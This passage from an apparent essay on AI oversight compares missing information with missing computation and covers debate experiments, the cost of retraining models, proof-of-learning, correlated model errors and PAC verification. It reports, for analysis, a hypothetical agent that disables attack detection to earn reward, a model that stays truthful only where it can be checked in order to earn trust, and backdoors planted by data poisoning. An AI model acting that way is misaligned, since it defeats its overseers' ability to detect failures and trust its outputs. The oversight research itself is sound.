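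An overseer may have read everything relevant without drawing the conclusion. If Swanson's 59 articles averaged 5,000 words, a person could read them all in about 20 hours and still not connect fish oil with Raynaud's disease. But once someone points out the connection, the reader can follow it in a minute. Similarly, it is easy to see that dominoes can't cover McCarthy's chequerboard once someone mentions that the two missing corners are the same colour.

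Finally, an overseer may be unable to generalize over the whole collection of texts. The language models that beat neuroscientists at identifying real abstracts had probably learned many weak links between methods and findings. No single article contains such a link, and nobody has a short argument for it. A hint like the one that works for the chequerboard won't convey these links to the overseer, because the evidence for them is spread thinly across thousands of texts.

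Christiano discussed this difficulty in a 2019 online exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai about an AI agent that learns from an overseer's approval. Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions reliably turn out well although it is very hard to discover why, so an overseer that rejected them all would end up with a much less useful agent than a less careful competitor would.

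The overseer could instead approve of such actions because they have worked before. But then the agent may know something about them that the overseer doesn't. Christiano's example was an agent assigned to protect a computer network that gets a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack. It might learn to disable the means of detecting attacks. The overseer could watch every bit that crosses the network and still not notice.

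Dai then suggested that the problem arises because training has worked all the past data into the agent, giving it a kind of memory, whereas the overseer starts afresh with each new action. If so, letting the overseer consult the training data might fix the problem, though Dai suspected that it wouldn't work well enough. Christiano agreed that the agent learns facts from its training data. He thought that access to the same data was a reason to think the problem isn't obviously impossible, but that it doesn't solve it. Training adjusts the agent's weights in whatever way helps it succeed, and nobody can guarantee that an overseer studying the data by some explicit method would find everything the agent had learned.

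Dai's remedy gives the overseer the source material but not the computation. That works for an overseer who doesn't have the data and, with a good index, for one who hasn't read it. It does little for an overseer who can't generalize from it, which was the case Christiano worried about.

### The learner's prior

The rules of chess entail the value of every position, so two reasoners with unlimited computation must agree on it. Measured structures and published texts don't entail anything about the next protein or experiment, so a learner has to generalize from them. How it generalizes depends on what it assumed before it saw the data.

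Suppose a sequence begins 2, 4, 8. One rule is that each number is double the last, which makes the next number 16. Another is that the $n$-th number is $n^2 - n + 2$, the largest number of regions into which $n$ circles can divide a plane, which makes it 14. For any two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ and data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

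Both rules fit the three numbers perfectly, so the first fraction on the right is 1. Someone who thought the doubling rule was nine times as likely as the other rule before seeing the numbers still thinks so afterwards. More computation wouldn't settle which rule is right, but a fourth number would.

A reasoner who always favours the shortest program that fits the data is still choosing a prior, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Finzi and colleagues give the standard result that the shortest programs for an object in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the object is. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, a difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. Enough data will overcome that difference, but when data are thin, the choice of language could determine the answer.

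In a trained network, the prior comes from the architecture, the training method and the random seed. A better prior can make up for missing data, as OpenFold's better design did for about 99% of the measurements that the first AlphaFold learned from. A different prior can also make a network worse, as some random seeds did to the copies of BERT.

If the developer has published the training procedure, the prior is public too, and an overseer with enough computation can work out everything the model would output. This is true even for AlphaFold and language models. But for these models, unlike in chess, the overseer can't work out from the data alone that the output is right, because another reasonable prior might lead to a different answer.

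A conclusion can be deducible from one body of material but require generalization from another. For example, a protein's shape may be deducible from physics, but predicting it from the Protein Data Bank requires generalizing from other proteins.

Sometimes an overseer can check a generalization with fairly little work. *Towards formalizing universality* considers a model that has learned a few axioms and makes short deductions from them. One axiom might be that Bob, a poker player, is more likely to twitch when he is lying. An overseer who can see the training data can calculate how probable the data are if the axioms are true, use Bayes' rule to conclude that the axioms are likely, and follow the deductions.

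For example, suppose that in 40 recorded hands, Bob twitched in 12 of the 20 in which he was bluffing and in 4 of the other 20. One hypothesis gives him a 60% chance of twitching when he bluffs and a 20% chance when he doesn't. The other gives him a 40% chance in every hand. The records are

$$\frac{0.6^{12} \times 0.4^{8} \times 0.2^{4} \times 0.8^{16}}{0.4^{16} \times 0.6^{24}} \approx 32$$

times as probable under the first hypothesis. An overseer who initially put the odds against it at 10 to 1 should now put them at about 3 to 1 in favour. If the initial odds against it were 100 to 1, the overseer should still doubt it.

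The calculation is easy because someone has already picked out twitching as the relevant cue. Training had to find that pattern among all the others that Bob's behaviour might have shown. The calculation would also be much harder if the model relied on a million faint cues that nobody could put into words.

A track record raises the same problem of priors. Suppose a procedure outputs mathematical statements, and every statement anyone has managed to check is true. This record fits the hypothesis that the procedure outputs only true statements and the hypothesis that it outputs true statements only where someone can check them equally well, and more checks of the same kind would not tell the two apart. People usually consider the first hypothesis much more probable a priori, and they are right about ordinary programs, but the second deserves more weight when the program benefits from earning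 trust.

### Hidden keys

In cryptography, missing computation can be hard to distinguish from missing information. As Finzi and colleagues note, no feasible program without the key can predict the next bit from a pseudorandom generator noticeably better than by guessing. Every new bit therefore looks like new information to an overseer without the key.

Under the first test, however, the overseer lacks only computation. Someone with unlimited computing power who had seen 1,000 bits could try every 256-bit key. Almost certainly, only the correct key would reproduce all 1,000 bits, and it would also generate the rest of the string. But there are about 10⁷⁷ keys, so trying them all at a billion billion per second would take more than 10⁵¹ years.

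The second test gives a far more practical answer, because anyone who receives the 256 bits can immediately produce the whole string. Both tests identify something that would let the overseer produce it, but the resources required differ enormously. For planning, the overseer should therefore treat the key as missing information. The tests show only what would be sufficient in principle, so they need to be accompanied by an estimate of those resources.

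An overseer who hasn't yet seen any of the string does lack information about the key, because no computation can recover a random choice that hasn't affected anything the overseer has seen. The same is true of a secret that someone has planted in a model's weights, if the overseer has seen neither the weights nor any output that the secret affects.

### Does the distinction matter when both are unaffordable?

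An overseer who can't pay a $12 billion bill may not care whether it is for computers or laboratories.

Whether the overseer lacks information or computation still affects what it can do next. If it lacks computation, it can buy more from anyone who sells it, at a price that tends to fall as hardware and methods improve. Nobody can withhold a calculation from an overseer that has the inputs and enough hardware. The overseer can also delegate the work to someone untrustworthy and often check the result. Two groups that distrust each other could each generate the seven-piece chess tables and compare the files, and a proof in Lean is equally good whoever found it. If the overseer instead lacks a fact, such as whether a drug worked, it must run a trial or rely on the people who ran one, who can withhold the result.

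The contrast has exceptions. No one knows a short way to confirm a regularity that a model has extracted from trillions of words, so an overseer who delegates that work must either trust whoever does it or have it done again. And some missing facts, such as a sentence in a library book, are easy to verify once someone says where to look. Still, an overseer who lacks only computation has options that an overseer who lacks facts doesn't, so there is good reason to find out which is missing before choosing a remedy.

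### Debate with a hidden text

Experiments on debate, a method for supervising AI systems, come close to testing the two gaps separately. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the judges lacked information that the debaters had. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or about 5,000 words, and each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

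Each debate lasted three rounds, and its transcript was at most 900 words, less than a fifth of a typical story. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. The researchers told the judges to trust only the marked quotations. To get strong arguments, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each one and kept the version that a second model, which hadn't seen the story, rated most persuasive. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

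| What the judge had | Language-model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | At least 89% (expected) |

The second test is to show the judge the story, which raised the language model's accuracy from about chance to 92.5%. The judge's limits as a reasoner account for only the remaining few points. Debate closed 62% of the gap between the model's accuracy with nothing and its accuracy with the story. The accuracy figure for people who read the whole story comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expected a higher figure on the questions they selected. Debate closed 97% of the human gap if people with the story would score 89%, and 70% if they would score 100%.

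The human judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. In debates where the judge didn't interact with the debaters, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and their accuracy on those was 94%. Letting judges question the debaters didn't improve accuracy. Judges usually erred because the debater with the correct answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

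Khan and colleagues found that a language-model judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Extra persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the correct answer. Consultants, who have no opponent to expose a misleading quotation, benefited most when they were defending the wrong answer.

All of this depends on the checked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. They add that stronger models may have knowledge in their weights that no one can easily cite or verify. A model that has generalized over a whole literature has this kind of knowledge, since no passage it could quote would contain what it learned.

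### Debate without a hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) later tested other kinds of gap. The experiments used nine tasks with 128 questions each and generated about 5 million model responses. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images, everyone had the same material and the judge was usually a weaker model than the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the weakest judge was Gemma 7B, a small open model.

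Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the comparison with a judge who answers without help is more important. When an article was hidden from the judge, judges did better with a debate than with no help, though not as well as with the article itself. On tasks without a hidden article, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none.

This suggests that a debate can supply a judge with missing facts much more easily than with missing ability. A quotation can show what happened in a story, and a program can confirm that the quotation is real. A judge who can't solve a hard problem may also be unable to tell which of two confident solutions contains the mistake. This explanation fits the pattern, but Kenton and colleagues did not test it in isolation.

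However, the tasks without an article don't isolate computation. A weak model can fail a question about law or history because its weights lack a fact that the stronger model has, which is a gap in information. Of the nine tasks, the school mathematics problems and a set of artificial logic puzzles are the purest tests of computation, since each question contains everything needed to answer it. A set of very difficult science questions comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it appears in one version where the debaters have an article explaining the answer and another where nobody does.

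Kenton and colleagues also give reasons why debate might do better than their results suggest. Developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, so the models may be unfamiliar with judging debates. The debaters had no training in debate, and the theoretical case for accurate judgments depends on such training. Results before 2024 were also mixed. They report that early experiments with human debaters and judges on the same kind of reading questions found no significant benefit. A 2023 study found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

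More recent work still hides the text from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes debates over the same collection of reading questions, in which the judge sees only the debate transcript. It presents this as a way to make the result depend on the quality of the arguments, and so to compare the debaters' reasoning skill. Because the judge lacks the text, such debates can't show whether a weak reasoner could supervise a strong one when both have the same material.

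Outside the laboratory, people rarely have two opposing models to listen to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. It adds that in experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

An ordinary assistant differs from those consultants in one respect, because nobody assigns it the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues tested this too, by letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judges were as likely to be convinced when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. Suppose a model is right on 80% of two-choice questions and a judge accepts its answer 90% of the time in either case. The judge is then right on

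$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of the questions, and would do better to accept every answer without asking for reasons. In the version with two debaters, where one of them chose its side, the judges were slightly less accurate when that debater had chosen correctly and much better at noticing when it hadn't.

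## What it would cost to derive the whole model again

An overseer who can't rely on a model's own arguments could train a second model from the same source material. This re-derivation repeats the computation without copying anything from the original model. For a language model, the main part of the cost is easy to estimate.

### The arithmetic of a training run

If a model has $N$ weights and trains on $D$ tokens, its training compute in FLOP is approximately

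$$C \approx 6ND.$$

For each token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. The formula leaves out comparing tokens with one another (attention), which is typically less than 10% of the total, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active weights in $N$.

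Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

$$6 \times 405 \times 10^{9} \times 15.6 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips (GPUs), each of which sustained about 400 trillion operations per second, around 40% of its maximum. At that speed, the run should take

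$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 26 \text{ million GPU-hours}.$$

*A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the reported figure, 30.84 million, in an updated table. Part of the difference probably comes from lost time. In one 54-day period, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, 148 of them due to faulty GPUs.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At those prices, the reported GPU-hours would cost $46 million to $93 million, or $62 million at $2. The run would take 78 days on all 16,384 GPUs.

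### Frontier models

The largest training run of known size, which produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. At Llama's efficiency, repeating it would take about 350 million H100-hours, or $700 million at $2 an hour. The developers of the strongest 2026 models haven't published their training compute. Some outside estimates exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 billion on the same assumptions. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the actual cost could be lower.

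Few organisations could pay this much, but those that could would finish the training quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI stopped all other work on them, and they worked together as efficiently as Meta's chips did, it could repeat a run of Grok 4's size in nine days.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though not smoothly. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, if it had followed the trend of earlier GPT models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it broke that trend. Developers had begun to put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training favours the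 successful attempts.

The formula $6ND$ doesn't cover reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model first has to generate the attempts it trains on, and generating text uses a chip's capacity less efficiently than training on existing text. Denain and Wu therefore assume that each operation costs considerably more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

### What the final run leaves out

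A developer also pays for experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% of $216 million at the Chinese company Z.ai, and 22.6% of $141 million at its rival MiniMax. If Meta's final run was about a tenth of its total, as at OpenAI, the computing behind Llama 3.1 cost roughly $600 million.

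These shares are in dollars. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the cost. The estimates are also uncertain. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million.

Someone who repeats a run from a complete published recipe can skip most of the exploration. Meta, for example, trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP each to choose the size of its largest one. A hundred runs at that maximum would add less than 3% to the compute used for the final run. Anyone can now read in Meta's paper that the results suggested 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta used.

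The data preparation is harder to avoid. Meta removed duplicate pages, documents and lines, sorted text into 176 languages, and tested different mixtures on small models. It settled on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. It also used Llama 2, its previous model, to rate the quality of web pages, and trained faster programs to reproduce those ratings. The selection of Llama 3's training text therefore depended partly on Llama 2's output. A strict re-derivation would have to train Llama 2 as well, though this would add only about 2% to the compute. A larger obstacle is that Meta released Llama 3's weights but not its training text.

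### Reproductions and their prices

People have reproduced several well-known models, usually for much less than the original cost. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with a run that took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Further runs on the leaderboard of nanochat, his open-source training program, cut the time to 2.76 hours within a week. By 14 March it was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects. At the same hourly price, that run would have cost about $40.

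A larger budget can now produce a model that scores well above GPT-2. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model that one person trained in 43 hours on eight rented GPUs. It scored 0.384 on the CORE tests, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2.

The fall from $43,000 to $40 overstates how much cheaper it has become to derive GPT-2's abilities from raw text. Karpathy's January runs used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. Its creators had a version of Llama 3 rate a sample of pages, then trained a classifier on those ratings. So the cheap run benefited from a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

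Models with matching scores can also differ in what their weights store. In a related contest, entrants race to train a small language model to a fixed level of error on web text, using eight H100s. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by having the network look up statistics about short sequences of tokens instead of storing them in its weights. The new system predicts text as well as the old one, but some of the information it uses is in a table outside the network.

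In games, independent teams have matched or beaten the original models. Leela Chess Zero began in 2018, and in 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer chess championship. The tournament by Ruoss and colleagues showed that its later networks are far stronger than AlphaZero's when both play without search. Volunteers ran the self-play games on their own computers, so the project's total cost is hard to state. In Go, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo, trained on 2,000 GPUs for about nine days. David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, which surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu estimates that this took a fiftieth of the computation.

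OpenFold reproduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and engineers have since made such training much faster. *ScaleFold* (2024) reports that Nvidia completed the main part of the training in 10 hours on up to 2,080 H100s, which would cost at most $42,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This doesn't include the cost of measuring the structures or computing the sequence alignments. The alignments take far more processor time than a researcher with one machine could supply.

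In May 2024 DeepMind published the method for AlphaFold 3, at first without the code, which tested whether outsiders could work from a description alone. By September the company Chai Discovery had released Chai-1, which it had trained on 128 GPUs for about 30 days. That is 92,000 GPU-hours, or $184,000 at $2 an hour. On a standard test of how proteins hold small molecules, Chai-1 got 77% right and AlphaFold 3 got 76%. Researchers at MIT followed in November with Boltz-1, which had open code and weights. These teams could start from public structures and a published design, and could also train on predictions from AlphaFold 2.

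### How fast the price falls

Karpathy's comparison implies that the cost of training a GPT-2-level model fell about 2.5-fold a year, through both cheaper hardware and better methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counted only the operations needed to train image-recognition models. By 2019, matching a landmark 2012 network took 44 times less compute, so the amount needed halved about every 16 months.

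Ho and colleagues estimate a halving every eight months for language models, which implies a 2.8-fold fall per year from better methods alone. That is faster than Karpathy's figure, which includes hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) offers a likely reason. It finds that much of the measured progress comes from methods that help more as compute grows, and that progress for small models has been far slower. No single rate therefore applies to every model. If Karpathy's rate held for Llama 3.1, the $62 million run of 2024 would cost about $7 million by December 2026.

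Frontier training compute grows faster than these costs fall. Each year, an overseer with a fixed budget can reproduce last year's model more easily than it could a year earlier, but it falls further behind the newest one.

### The delay before others catch up

Cost is hard to estimate when developers keep their methods secret, but anyone can measure how long other developers take to match a model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and looked up when a closed model first reached each one's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

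The delay has been similar for several years. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average delay of four months since January 2026.

Gaps in particular skills can be larger than general scores suggest. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had measured delays of up to 10 months through most of 2025.

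These delays show how soon a well-funded competitor can produce something comparable, but not whether it could do so independently, because it may learn from the leader's publications, behaviour and outputs. They are also measured from public release, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Even a three-month delay is too long for an overseer who has to judge a new model before it goes into use.

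### Why distillation is copying

Producing a second model by distillation takes much less computation. DeepSeek, for example, trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of R1. It scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with extensive reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0%. The distilled model learned methods that R1 had found through much trial and error.

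In a larger case that Denain and Wu mention, Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. If each contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Llama 3.1's training text.

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied attempts to copy image and text classifiers by querying them, and found that success depended mainly on whether the copier already had examples like those in the original's training data. With such examples, the original model did little more than label them. Labeling one standard collection of 60,000 pictures would cost about $2,400. A copier without suitable pictures might need 20 million queries, which would be cheaper than labeling the collection only at less than 0.012 cents each. A copier with 3,000 suitable pictures would break even at 80 cents per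 query. Shafran and colleagues conclude that copiers often bear costs comparable to the owner's.

A distilled model can't confirm its teacher's answers, however little it costs to train. By the data processing inequality, a student that learns about a fact only through its teacher's answers adds no information about that fact for someone who already has those answers. If the teacher gives the wrong boiling point for a solvent, the student will probably give the same wrong value, so their agreement is not evidence that the value is correct.

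A student can even pick up traits that its training examples don't appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a copy of the original model named the owl as its favourite animal in 60% of its answers, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Someone overseeing distillation may therefore read every example and still miss what the student learns from them.

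### What a second model is worth

Successfully deriving the model again produces another set of weights that no one can read. The overseer knows the data and code behind this second model, and knows that the original developer did not plant anything in its weights. The overseer could use the second model and discard the first, but still cannot explain either model's answers, and can use the second to check the first only by comparing them.

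Suppose two models each answer a two-choice question wrongly with probability $e$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e).$$

If $e = 0.1$ and the errors are independent, the models agree on 82% of questions and are right on 98.8% of those. If $\rho = 0.6$ instead, they agree on 92.8% and are right on 93.1% of those. If $\rho = 1$, they always agree and are right on 90% of questions, the same accuracy the overseer would get from one model.

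Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

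*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected if errors were independent. The measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

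In the example above with $\rho = 0.6$, this is (0.928 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.6. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

Knight and Leveson (1986) found the same problem in independently written programs. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without working together, and ran each version on a million test cases. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, they report that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same parts.

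Re-derivation makes the difficulty worse because, by definition, it uses the same source material. If a false claim is common in the training text, both models may learn it. Their agreement helps rule out errors caused by an unlucky seed, a software bug or tampering with the weights, but not errors in the text. To check for those, the overseer needs a model based on something else. For example, a protein-folding simulation that agrees with AlphaFold is better evidence than a second AlphaFold trained on the same archive.

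Disagreement between models can be more useful than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong. In the game where Stockfish rated the position an easy win and Monroe and Chalmers' network rated it a probable draw, the conflict alone was enough reason to examine the position more closely. A second model can therefore help an overseer decide what to check when they can't check everything.

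### Proving that a training run took place

If the developer can prove how it trained the model, the overseer may not need to repeat the whole run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this. The developer saves the model's state at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier then picks some intervals, repeats the training for each, and checks that the results match the saved states.

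If a fraction $f$ of the intervals are forged and the verifier checks $k$ at random, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

Suppose the developer divides the Llama 3.1 run into 10,000 intervals and forges 1% of them. Checking 300 intervals at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery. Each check takes about 3,100 GPU-hours, so 300 checks would cost $1.9 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or 3% of the cost of the full run. But if only one interval is forged, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it.

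The developer also has to store the model's state at each interval. Each saved state contains the weights and the running averages that training uses to adjust them, which take up about 12 bytes per parameter, or 5 terabytes in total. Ten thousand saved states would fill 49 petabytes, about a fifth of the storage system that Meta used for the run.

Rounding creates a more serious problem. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding can make two honest runs drift apart, and the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a forger can exploit this tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the need for this tolerance by recording how certain numbers were rounded. Different types of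 GPU then gave identical results for a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

Cryptographic proofs let a verifier check a training run without repeating any of it. The developer produces a short certificate that would be practically impossible to create unless every step had followed the stated procedure. The extra computation falls to the developer. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues trained an image network with 10 million parameters. The proof took 15 minutes for each training step, more than 100,000 times as long as the few milliseconds a GPU needs for an ordinary step. Verification took 130 milliseconds, however many steps the run had.

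*zkDL* (2023) took less than a second to prove each training step for a simpler network of the same size, but that is still about a thousand times as long as the step ordinarily takes. At that overhead, a proof for Llama 3.1 would cost about $60 billion.

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the stated code produced these weights from the stated data, which may still be bad. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters with 250 malicious documents. A proof of training would be valid even if the data included such documents, and the overseer would still have to find them.

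### Verifying what a model learned

The overseer can also ignore how the training happened and test the result. To estimate a model's error rate to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of being right, it is enough to check

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

randomly chosen answers. For an estimate within one percentage point at 99% confidence, this is about 26,500 answers, however large the model is and however long it trained. The overseer needs the correct answers to these questions, and they must be typical of the questions the model will face later.

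Such a test doesn't show whether the developer did the job well. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, the data may be too noisy for any model to do better, or the developer may have stopped early or held back a better model. To find out, the overseer apparently has to learn from the data too.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked whether an untrusted developer could convince the overseer with less data than that. They call the task PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of possible rules and $L(h)$ the error rate of rule $h$ on examples from an unknown source. The verifier exchanges messages with a prover, draws some labelled examples of its own, and then either outputs a rule $h$ or rejects. The protocol must meet two conditions, whatever the source of examples:

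- With an honest prover, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that the verifier outputs a rule with $L(h) \le \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} L(h') + \varepsilon$.
- With any prover, however deceptive, the probability is at most $\delta$ that the verifier outputs a rule that fails this inequality.

The data needed for learning depends on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Learning without help takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ random examples. Mutreja and Shafer (2023) proved a limit on how much a prover can save in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*. For every class of VC dimension $d$, and a fixed small $\delta$, PAC verification requires

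$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

random examples, meaning at least a constant times that number. With $d$ equal to one million, the verifier could at best need about a thousandth of the data, leaving constants aside.

Some classes come close to this limit. Goldwasser and colleagues' example cuts a line into $d$ sections and puts a threshold in each, with points to its right labelled 1 and points to its left labelled 0. To prove that no threshold does well in some section, the prover can point to a group of examples labelled 1 to the left of a group labelled 0. Any threshold must get at least one group entirely wrong. The verifier then only needs to check that these groups are as common as the prover says. Checking a stated distribution over $d$ outcomes takes about $\sqrt{d}$ examples, while estimating an unknown one takes about $d$. Similarly, someone can detect that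 a million-sided die is badly loaded after a few thousand rolls by counting repeated results.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends the approach to other classes. One consists of rules that have $n$ yes-or-no inputs but depend on only $k$ of them. The prover finds which inputs matter. The number of examples the verifier needs grows as $2^k$ and doesn't depend on $n$. For $k = 10$, this is on the order of a thousand examples, whether the rule has a hundred inputs or a million.

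But a prover doesn't always help. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class for which verification takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. The known savings are for simple, exactly defined classes, very different from the set of rules a large language model could learn. The guarantee also covers only the average error. A rule that is wrong once in a thousand questions passes easily at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, even if the overseer is about to act on the wrong answer.

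## What it costs to check one answer

Instead of training a second model, an overseer can check each answer before relying on it. If the overseer relies on $n$ answers and each check costs $v$, checking is cheaper than deriving the model again as long as

$$nv < R,$$

where $R$ is the cost of re-derivation. Suppose $R$ is $62 million, the price of repeating Llama 3.1's final training run, and an expert paid $85 an hour takes an hour to check an answer. The overseer could then check about 730,000 answers for the same money. A hospital that asks a model for a few hundred second opinions a year will never reach that number. ChatGPT, at its 2025 rate of 18 billion messages a week, received that many messages every 25 seconds.

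The comparison makes re-derivation look better than it is, because a second model gives the overseer only another answer, often with the same errors. A good check can establish that the original answer is right.

Checking can also take less work per answer as $n$ grows. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* points out that for some kinds of task, such as translation, people can write a single program that generates the specification for every case. A computer then tests each result against its specification. People do their part once, just as a model is trained once, and each new answer needs only an automatic test that takes little compute.

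### Testing an output without trusting the program

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave the idea a precise form in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Let $P$ be a program that supposedly computes a function $f$, and let $x$ be the input of interest. A program checker may run $P$ on $x$ and on other inputs of its choice, and it then accepts or rejects. For a chosen security level $k$, it must meet two conditions:

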